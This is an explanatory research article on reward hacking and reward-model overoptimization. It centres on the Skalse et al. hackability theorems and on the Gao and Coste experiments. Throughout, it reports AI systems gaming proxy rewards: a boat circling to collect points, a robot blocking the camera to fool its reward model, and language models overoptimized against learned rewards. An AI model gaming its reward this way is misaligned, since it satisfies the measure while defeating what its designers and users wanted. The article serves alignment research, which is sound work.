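# Reward hacking and reward model overoptimization: the work of David Krueger's Cambridge group

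## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and the Krueger group

Reward hacking is a failure in which an AI system raises the score it trains on while doing worse at what its designers wanted. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The trained program steered its boat in circles in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

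Nothing had gone wrong with the learning algorithm. The program's *policy*, the rule that says which action (or which probabilities over actions) it takes in each state of the game, was a very good one by the measure that OpenAI had supplied. That measure was a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward, and the usual yardstick is the policy's value,

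$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

the total reward that the policy $\pi$ earns on average. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy's value depends on which reward function is used to measure it. The *true reward* captures what the designers want, which for the boat is roughly a fast finish ahead of the others. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect one on which the system actually trains, here the game's points. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the points would reflect the race, and for the policies that human players follow, they more or less do. But the circling policy has a high value under the proxy and a very low one under the true reward. The problem is not limited to machines. Alongside the boat, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and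 colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings.

### Learning the reward from people

Clark and Amodei suggested several fixes, including having people judge the quality of the play. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Leike, Krueger and colleagues built a research programme on that idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People give feedback on a system's behaviour, a neural network called the *reward model* learns from that feedback to score behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores. The programme assumes that a model can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy" and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds,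 people could train systems to do things they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues did not promise that the programme would succeed.

A learned reward is still a proxy, and a policy can exploit it much as the boat exploited the points. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model.

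Developers of language models use the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from demonstrations of good answers. The prompt now plays the part of the state, the answer is the action, and the language model is the policy. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. From many thousands of these comparisons the developers train the reward model, typically another language model with its word-predicting output layer swapped for one that gives a single number. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

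$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the person picks A. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as it can. Since the formula uses only gaps, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

There are two common ways of putting the reward model to work. *Best-of-n sampling* (BoN) leaves the language model's weights alone. The model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns whichever one the reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ means a harder push on the reward model. Researchers express how hard in terms of *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n there is a formula:

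$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. The derivation of the formula assumes no ties. Let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer on the proxy. For a single random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-$n$ answers, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$.

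With $n = 1$ there is no selection and the formula gives zero. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to $n = 12{,}500$, where the formula gives $\log 12{,}500 - 12{,}499/12{,}500 \approx 9.43 - 0.99992 \approx 8.4$ nats. At that scale, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues roughly 700 hours on A100 chips.

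*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the other method, does change the weights. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm shifts the weights in small steps towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, so that an answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ earns

$$R(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{PPO}}(a \mid q)}{\pi^{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid q)},$$

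where $\pi^{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi^{\mathrm{PPO}}$ the model as it now stands. Suppose training has made some answer ten times as probable as it was. The log ratio is then 2.3, and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.01 takes 0.023 off the answer's score. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the log ratio is exactly the KL divergence, so $\beta$ is a price per nat. The reason to charge it is that the reward model learned from answers of the kind the original model writes, and its scores for very different ones deserve less trust.

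### The gold score rises and then falls

Measuring how far a language model can be optimized against a proxy reward before the proxy stops being useful would take a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead uses a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the human judges. This *gold reward model* labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. In this artificial setting, the true reward can be computed at any time by running the gold model. The ensemble experiment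 of Coste and colleagues builds directly on this method.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. The falling stretch is *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues also found that simple curves fit the gold score. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and set the original model's average score to zero. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

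with constants $a$ and $b$ that take different values for the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by $d = a/b$, twice as far out, the whole gain has gone. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and comes down more gently (close to zero it is not to be trusted, because its slope there is infinite). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment out to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the prediction held. That is a better test than most fitted curves get.

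Simple random noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would never go down. With equal variance in the noise and the gold score, each extra point of proxy would still bring half a point of gold. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either a different kind of noise or something other than noise is at work. The boat is an example of the latter, because the gap between scoring points and racing is not random.

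Larger proxy reward models did better, and their curves changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

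Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Its only effect was similar to stopping the training early. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings. The warning matters because Coste and colleagues later stopped overoptimization under PPO by combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty.

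The gold model stands in for human judgement, but it comes from the same family of networks as the proxies and probably makes some of the same errors. If so, the experiment understates how far a proxy can drift from human judgement. Still, the rise and fall does not seem to be limited to one laboratory's models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fitted some newer methods, which adjust the language model directly on the comparisons and train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

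What Gao and colleagues could not find was a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. While $K$ is the smaller term, more optimization pays. Once $\log M$ is the smaller, further optimization has nothing left to draw on and risks overoptimizing. The logarithm is rather discouraging: twice as many comparisons justify only about 0.7 nats more. The theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve, which sounds too crude to work. Yet when Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons,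 the law accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

### The group and its two papers

David Krueger, the second author of the 2018 reward modelling programme, worked on it as an intern at DeepMind. He was at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. There he led a research group on deep learning, AI alignment and AI safety within the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). The group is also known as KASL, which Karim Abdel Sadek, a research intern there in 2024, spells out as Krueger AI Safety Lab. According to IVADO, a Montreal AI consortium, Krueger has been an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal since 2024. He is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, which says he did his graduate work there.

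"Krueger's Cambridge group" is a loose label for the people behind the two papers, since Krueger is the only author of both. He shared equal credit for the reward hacking paper with Joar Skalse, who was at Oxford. Their coauthors were Nikolaus Howe, who was at Mila and the Université de Montréal, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a doctoral student of Krueger and Rich Turner at Cambridge. On the ensemble paper, Thomas Coste, Krueger and his doctoral student Usman Anwar were at Cambridge, and Robert Kirk was at University College London.

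The first paper appears under two titles. The proceedings page of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it in 2022, lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the paper itself is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The "Gaming" title probably comes from an earlier version for ICML, another conference, in which Skalse and colleagues discussed the same subject using the terms "gaming" and "ungameable" proxies.

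Both papers give reasons to doubt the first assumption of the 2018 programme, that a learned reward can be accurate enough to optimize. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a safe proxy can exist, meaning one for which no change of policy that raises the proxy value lowers the true value. They consider whether any pair of policies breaks this condition, and make no assumption about the path training takes between them. Coste and colleagues start from a proxy already known to be unsafe, the kind that Gao and colleagues had measured, and ask how to limit the damage. The path of training is central to their question because optimizing even a bad proxy raises the true value until it peaks.

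## The definition of hackability and the impossibility proof

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Fix an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the value of a policy under the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The two are *hackable* on $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

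If the policy set contains no such pair, the two reward functions are *unhackable*. Both inequalities are strict, so a change of policy that raises the proxy value and leaves the true value unchanged does not make them hackable.

A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put all the policies in the same order. Both cases are unhackable but uninteresting. The interesting case would be a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but drops some of the true reward's distinctions without reversing any. Ordinary functions can be related in this way. Skalse's later summary on the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of tanh, which rises along the whole number line, and ReLU, which is zero for negative numbers and rises after that. ReLU misses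 every difference between negative numbers, but it never reverses tanh's order.

The definition covers any two policies in the set, however bad, because nobody can predict which policies optimisation will pass through. Skalse and colleagues define "optimising" as a search that produces one policy after another and tends towards higher proxy value. Checking only the policy that is best under the proxy is not enough, since training often settles on a worse one. A better search can also change behaviour suddenly. They cite a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, which learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

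The definition is also symmetric: swap $\pi$ with $\pi'$ and the two reward functions change places. That looks odd, because one of them is supposed to be the proxy. Skalse and colleagues considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy value rises. But any hackable pair, taken in the right order, is already such a sequence, so the restriction would change nothing. (They concede that the definition is arguably too strict.)

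### A robot that cleans three rooms

Suppose a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owner cares about all three equally. The true reward is then [1, 1, 1], or one point for each room cleaned. The robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, so it has eight possible policies.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen and is unhackable. When one policy beats another under this proxy, it does so by at least one point, and the kitchen can offset at most one point of true reward, so the policy that wins under the proxy at worst ties under the true reward. The proxy [1, 0, 0] also leaves out the bedroom and is hackable. Cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 under this proxy but loses by 1 to 2 under the true reward.

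Rounding the rewards can also produce either a hackable or an unhackable proxy. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of one point each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a proxy can omit details as long as everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any detail that stays in. The "details" here have to include differences between rooms. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.1 and the kitchen 0.5, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either other room but more than the 0.1 difference between them. As a result, the proxy ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together, by 1.1 to 1, while the true reward ranks it below them,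 by 1.1 to 1.5.

Now let the robot randomise. It might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing.

| Policy | True [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], the randomising policy scores 0.6 and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0. Under the true reward, they score 0.6 and 1, so the proxy that was safe for eight policies is now hackable. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would also make the proxy hackable, because the attic and the kitchen tie under the true reward and randomising breaks the tie. The safe rounding proxy fails in the same way. Cleaning the kitchen nine times in ten scores 0.9 under that proxy and 1.8 under the true reward, while always cleaning the attic scores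 1 under both.

### Value is linear in visit counts

The robot acts only once. To deal with behaviour that unfolds over many steps, Skalse and colleagues describe a policy by its *visit counts*,

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Each such occasion adds $\gamma^t$ to the count and $\gamma^t R(s,a)$ to the total reward. Adding up the rewards by state and action instead of by time step therefore gives

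$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

A policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function gives each coordinate a weight, and the policy's value is the weighted sum. Policies of equal value therefore lie on a flat surface, and all such surfaces for one reward function are parallel. Changing the reward function can tilt the surfaces, but they stay flat. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of achievable visit counts as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners all come from deterministic policies.

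The robot's policies form a cube whose three coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room. The eight deterministic policies are the corners, and randomised policies fill in the rest. Planes of equal true value cross planes of equal proxy value at an angle, and at each crossing there is a wedge in which one value goes up and the other goes down. Even if no corner lies in a wedge, some randomised policies do.

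### The mixing argument

The impossibility result is easiest to prove for *non-stationary* policies, whose actions may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ are unhackable on the set of all such policies and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy $\pi^\star$ is best under both. To find it, take the policies that are best under $R_2$ and choose the one among them with the highest $J_1$. If any other policy had a higher $J_1$, unhackability would rule out a lower $J_2$, so that policy would also be best under $R_2$ and would have been the one to choose. By the same reasoning some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst under both.
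2. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and then follows $\pi^\star$ throughout with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ throughout otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both values climb in a straight line from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has the same $J_1$ as exactly one mixture, $\pi_\alpha$, and the same $J_2$ as exactly one mixture, $\pi_\beta$.
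4. Suppose $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$, and let $\delta$ be the point halfway between them. Then $\pi_\delta$ has a higher $J_1$ than $\pi$ and a lower $J_2$, which makes the reward functions hackable. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the same happens with the roles exchanged. So $\alpha = \beta$.
5. Every policy thus has a single position between 0 and 1 that fixes both its values. Both reward functions rank policies by that position, so they are equivalent.

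The robot illustrates the fourth step. Cleaning only the kitchen earns one third of the maximum under the true reward and zero under the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The midpoint is one sixth, so consider a policy that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise cleans nothing. It scores higher than the kitchen-only policy under the proxy (1/3 to 0) but lower under the true reward (1/2 to 1).

The argument does not carry over directly to *stationary* policies, which choose an action based only on the current state, because an agent following a mixture has to remember which policy the coin toss selected. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway in which an agent can move left or right. Mixing "always left" with "always right" means picking a direction once and sticking to it, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives an agent that chooses again at every step and wanders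 back and forth.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) gives an even smaller environment in which the difference can be calculated. It has one state and two actions, one that stays in the state and one that ends the episode. Staying with probability $p$ gives the "stay" action a visit count of $p/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always staying gives 10 and never staying gives 0. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose between those two policies gives 5 on average, but averaging their action probabilities ($p = 0.5$) gives about 0.91.

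A result by Laroche and colleagues solves this problem. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ below 1, every non-stationary policy has a stationary counterpart with exactly the same visit counts. In this example, the counterpart is the policy that stays with probability 10/11. Value depends only on visit counts, so one can replace each mixture with its counterpart and apply the argument to the set of all stationary policies. Skalse and colleagues used a more difficult proof that also covers much smaller sets of policies.

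### Open sets and Theorem 1

A set of stationary policies is *open* if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to the action probabilities that keeps their sum at 1 gives another policy in the set. This implies that every action has a positive probability in every state, so the agent has some chance of reaching every state. The visit counts then determine the policy, because $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent takes $a$. Skalse and colleagues combine this one-to-one match with invariance of domain, a standard theorem of topology, to show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open region of visit counts. Inside that region, the flat geometry of the previous argument applies again.

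The proof starts with any two policies that tie under $R_1$ and a third point inside the open region. The triangle between the three can be shrunk towards the third point until it fits inside the region. Because value is linear, the two shrunken points still tie under $R_1$. If the surfaces of equal $J_1$ and equal $J_2$ through one of them crossed, the region would contain a nearby policy with a higher $J_1$ and a lower $J_2$, and the reward functions would be hackable. Since they are assumed to be unhackable, the surfaces coincide. The other shrunken point therefore lies on both surfaces, and the original two policies also tie under $R_2$. The argument works in both directions, so the two reward functions have exactly the same ties. Because they are also unhackable, they must order the policies the same way.

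Any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies are equivalent on that set if it contains an open set (Theorem 1). The theorem requires a finite environment with at least two actions in which every state is reachable, but it holds however the environment responds to actions. It does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the robot's original eight, because they contain no open set.

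Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the set of all stationary policies. Corollary 2 applies it to two smaller sets. The first contains only the policies whose value is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. This restriction is natural because a good learning algorithm should not end up with the others. The second contains only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state give one action a probability of at least $\delta$, say 0.99. The theorem covers both sets because each contains an open set. An optimal policy with a tiny amount of randomness added everywhere is still within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and so are all policies close enough to it. Similarly, if a policy gives one action in each state a probability of 0.995 and every other action some of the rest, all policies close enough to it are still nearly deterministic. Skalse's forum summary adds a third set, the policies sufficiently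 close to a given base policy. A KL penalty confines training to roughly this set, so staying close to the original model does not by itself make a proxy unhackable.

In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues state a stronger result than they prove. They write that, if policies may randomise, no pair of reward functions is unhackable unless one of them is constant. But Theorem 1 also allows the two to be equivalent, meaning that they order policies the same way, as when one is double the other. It also allows one to be trivial, meaning that every policy has the same expected return, and a trivial reward function need not be constant. Suppose an agent starts at a door and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward is 9 for entering a room, −1 for each step spent in the room, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for waiting at the door. An agent that enters and stays forever gets a return of $9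 - (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0$. An agent that enters and leaves at once gets $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Every other policy also has an expected return of zero.

Such a reward is an instance of *potential shaping*. The designer gives each state a number, its potential (here 0 for the door and 10 for the room), and the reward for a move is the discounted potential of the new state minus that of the old one. Along any path, the terms cancel and leave only the starting potential. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), citing a proof by Skalse and Abate, lists all the changes to a reward function that preserve the order of policies: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. A non-trivial proxy that is unhackable on all stationary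 policies is therefore the true reward rewritten in one or more of these ways.

### A proof that does not need linearity

Skalse and colleagues present linearity as the key to their result, but Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion without it in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. They study a system that has the right reward but plans with a *world model*, an approximate account of how its environment responds to actions. They call the model exploitable if some pair of policies ranks in one order under the model and the opposite order in the real environment. Value is not linear in the probabilities that make up a world model, so the earlier proof does not apply.

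Their replacement uses the fact that, in a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Each value function has a gradient at each policy, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the two gradients differ in direction at some policy in an open set, some small step from that policy raises one value and lowers the other, so the two functions rank the policies before and after the step in opposite orders. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, the two functions agree on the order of all policies and are equivalent, because the values of a ratio of polynomials on an open set determine it everywhere. So any two value functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent disagree about some pair of policies in any set that contains an open set. Theorem 1 is the special case in which only the reward differs.

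This also explains why ReLU and tanh don't show how reward functions behave. ReLU is flat on half the number line and rises on the other half. A ratio of polynomials can't do this, because if it is flat on any open region, it is flat everywhere.

### From hackable to hacked

Skalse and colleagues draw two practical conclusions, though they caution against strong ones. First, if a designer rewards a robot only for cleaning, but the true reward reflects broader human values, the cleaning reward is a proxy for the true reward, and the two will be hackable. Reward functions would then have to encode broad human values or risk hacking, and Skalse and colleagues suspect that encoding them may be intractable. Second, they suggest looking at alternatives to maximising reward, such as imitation learning, or quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of policies.

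They also conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a safe and controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. This role is more modest than the one planned for learned rewards in the 2018 reward modelling programme.

For language models, "almost certainly" is about right, but Theorem 1 alone does not establish it. The theorem requires a set of policies that contains an open set. A network with a few billion weights can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible probability distributions over answers, and such a subset contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues say that their account of such infinite sets is incomplete. Experiments provide better evidence. Whenever Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall while the proxy score rose, they had found a hackable pair.

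A hackable proxy may still do no harm in a given training run, since hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues write. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxies by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings. Karwowski and colleagues, who include Skalse, ran a much larger test in small simulated environments. They blended the true reward with a second, random one in varying proportions and optimised each blend increasingly hard. By Theorem 1, practically all of these proxies are hackable, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That percentage should not be applied to language models, because the rewards were randomly generated and the environments were toy ones.

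The theorem also does not establish how large the loss is, and it could be tiny. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that one cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They propose comparing a policy with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. By that standard, a policy can be much worse than the best available one and still leave people better off.

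## Restricted policy sets and weaker definitions of hacking

Theorem 1 leaves two ways to get a proxy that is both safe and simpler than the true reward. A designer can restrict the set of policies until it contains no open set, or accept a safety condition weaker than unhackability. Skalse and colleagues worked out the first option in detail and sketched the second.

### Turning a reward until two policies tie

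Their Theorem 2 covers finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, then for any reward function $R_1$ there is a second reward function that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to $R_1$, and not equivalent to it.

The proof starts at $R_1$ and gradually changes its rewards until they reach $-R_1$, which reverses every preference. Policy values change continuously along the way, so no preference can reverse without first becoming a tie. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment at which some strict preference becomes a tie. The reward function at that moment is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ because no preference has reversed yet, and it is not equivalent to $R_1$ because of the new tie. Geometrically, the flat surfaces of equal value rotate until one of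 them touches two policies that were on different surfaces.

The cleaning robot shows the first part of such a path. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth [1, 1.5, 2], the eight deterministic policies all have different values. Lowering the kitchen's reward to 1.5 makes the kitchen tie with the bedroom, and the attic and kitchen together tie with the attic and bedroom. So [1, 1.5, 1.5] is an unhackable proxy for those eight policies. If the kitchen's reward goes any lower, the proxy ranks the bedroom above the kitchen and becomes hackable.

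The path also has to avoid trivial reward functions, because a proxy that ranks all policies equally is useless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected a mistake in this step in May 2026 by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. If $R_1$ ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, any other reward function either gives the same ranking and is equivalent, reverses it and is hackable, or ties the two policies and is trivial. The proxy in Theorem 2 therefore does not exist in this case.

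Adding more policies on the same line doesn't help. If a robot can only clean the attic, and does so with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, every reward function ranks the three policies in that order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The trivial reward functions, which rank them all equal, then separate $R_1$ from $-R_1$, so every path between the two passes through a trivial reward function. The original proof relied on the set of trivial reward functions being one dimension smaller than it is, which would let a path avoid it. A path can avoid it if there are three policies that are not on a line. The correction is minor, since hardly any policy set of practical interest lies on a line.

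### Simplifications

An unhackable proxy may add distinctions that the true reward lacks. Skalse and colleagues define a narrower relation that only removes them. $R_2$ is a *simplification* of $R_1$ if, for all policies in the set,

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi'),$$

and at least one strict preference of $R_1$ becomes a tie.

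For the robot whose owner values all rooms equally, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable but is not a simplification, because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen. The owner's reward, [1, 1, 1], has no non-trivial simplification. Any candidate must keep the three rooms tied, so it must have the form $[c, c, c]$. This is equivalent to the owner's reward if $c$ is positive, is trivial if $c$ is zero, and reverses the ordering if $c$ is negative. The less balanced reward [1, 1.5, 2] does have a non-trivial simplification, [1, 1.5, 1.5].

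Theorem 3 gives a general test for whether $R_1$ has a non-trivial simplification. Every tie in $R_1$ is an equation that a simplification must also satisfy. Multiples of $R_1$ satisfy these equations. If nothing else does, apart from changes that leave the order of policies alone, then the only path from $R_1$ to $-R_1$ passes through the trivial reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the equations leave at least one more independent direction, so that a path can avoid the trivial reward. The number of independent equations is the number of linearly independent differences in visit counts between policies of equal value. A reward function with many ties between very different policies therefore tends to have no non-trivial simplification.

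Under Corollary 3 as printed, a reward function with no ties on a set of at least two policies always has a non-trivial simplification. This contradicts the definition when there are exactly two policies, because removing the only distinction between them leaves a trivial reward. The cause is an off-by-one error in the printed condition of Theorem 3, which uses the number of independent visit-count vectors instead of the number of independent differences between them. Two policies have two independent vectors but only one difference. With the count corrected, Corollary 3 holds whenever the visit counts are not all on one line.

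### Four policies, twelve orders

Even in a tiny environment it can be hard to guess which distinctions a proxy can drop. Skalse and colleagues examine one with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1, where each action moves the agent to the state of the same number. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the policy that takes action $i$ in state 0 and action $j$ in state 1. The reward function is

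$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

with a row for each state and a column for each action, so taking action 1 in state 0 earns 3.

| Policy | Behaviour | $F(0,0)$ | $F(0,1)$ | $F(1,0)$ | $F(1,1)$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{00}$ | Go to state 0 and stay | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $\pi_{01}$ | Stay in the starting state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\pi_{11}$ | Go to state 1 and stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
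| $\pi_{10}$ | Switch states at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Changing the last entry of $R$ from 1 to 1.1 gives policy values of 1, 1.1, 3.15 and 5, with no ties. $R$ is a simplification of that reward function because it gives the two lowest policies equal value and keeps the rest of the order.

Not every merger is possible. The visit counts in the table imply that, under any reward function,

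$$J(\pi_{10}) + 3J(\pi_{01}) = 2J(\pi_{00}) + 2J(\pi_{11}).$$

So the four values cannot vary freely, and only 12 of the 24 strict orders are realisable. For instance, no reward function can put both $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ above the other two. Simplifying the order $\pi_{00} < \pi_{01} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{10}$ by tying the middle two turns the equation into $J(\pi_{10}) + J(\pi_{01}) = 2J(\pi_{00})$. The lowest value is then the average of two values that are at least as high, so all four must be equal. Tying any three policies also makes the fourth equal to them.

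Skalse later concluded that the finite-set result is unlikely to help much in practice. A small change to the true reward can be enough to produce an unhackable proxy on a finite set, so the proxy that the theorem guarantees may be nearly identical to the true reward. The construction also starts from the true reward, and a designer who had that would not need a proxy.

Some infinite policy sets also allow simplification. Suppose the true reward ranks policy A above B and B above C, and the proxy ties B with C. If the set contains A and every mixture of B and C, the proxy is a simplification, because it ties all the mixtures and ranks them below A. If the set also contains mixtures of A and C, the proxy is no longer a simplification. For example, if A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, following A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise has a true value of 0.8, which is less than B's,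 but the proxy ranks it above B. Neither set need contain an open set, so checking for one is not enough to tell whether a restricted set is safe.

### Tolerating small or unlikely mistakes

Skalse and colleagues suspected that the main problem with their definition was its symmetry. It counts a behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find that behaviour. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They did worry about such behaviours when they are simple, because a simple one could appear early in training and win the designers' trust before giving way to something worse. They suggested a *probabilistic* version, which would weigh misranked policies by how likely training is to reach them, and an *approximate* version, which would ignore a misranking unless the true values differ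 by more than some $\varepsilon$. The probabilistic version needs a theory of which policies training reaches, which they did not have.

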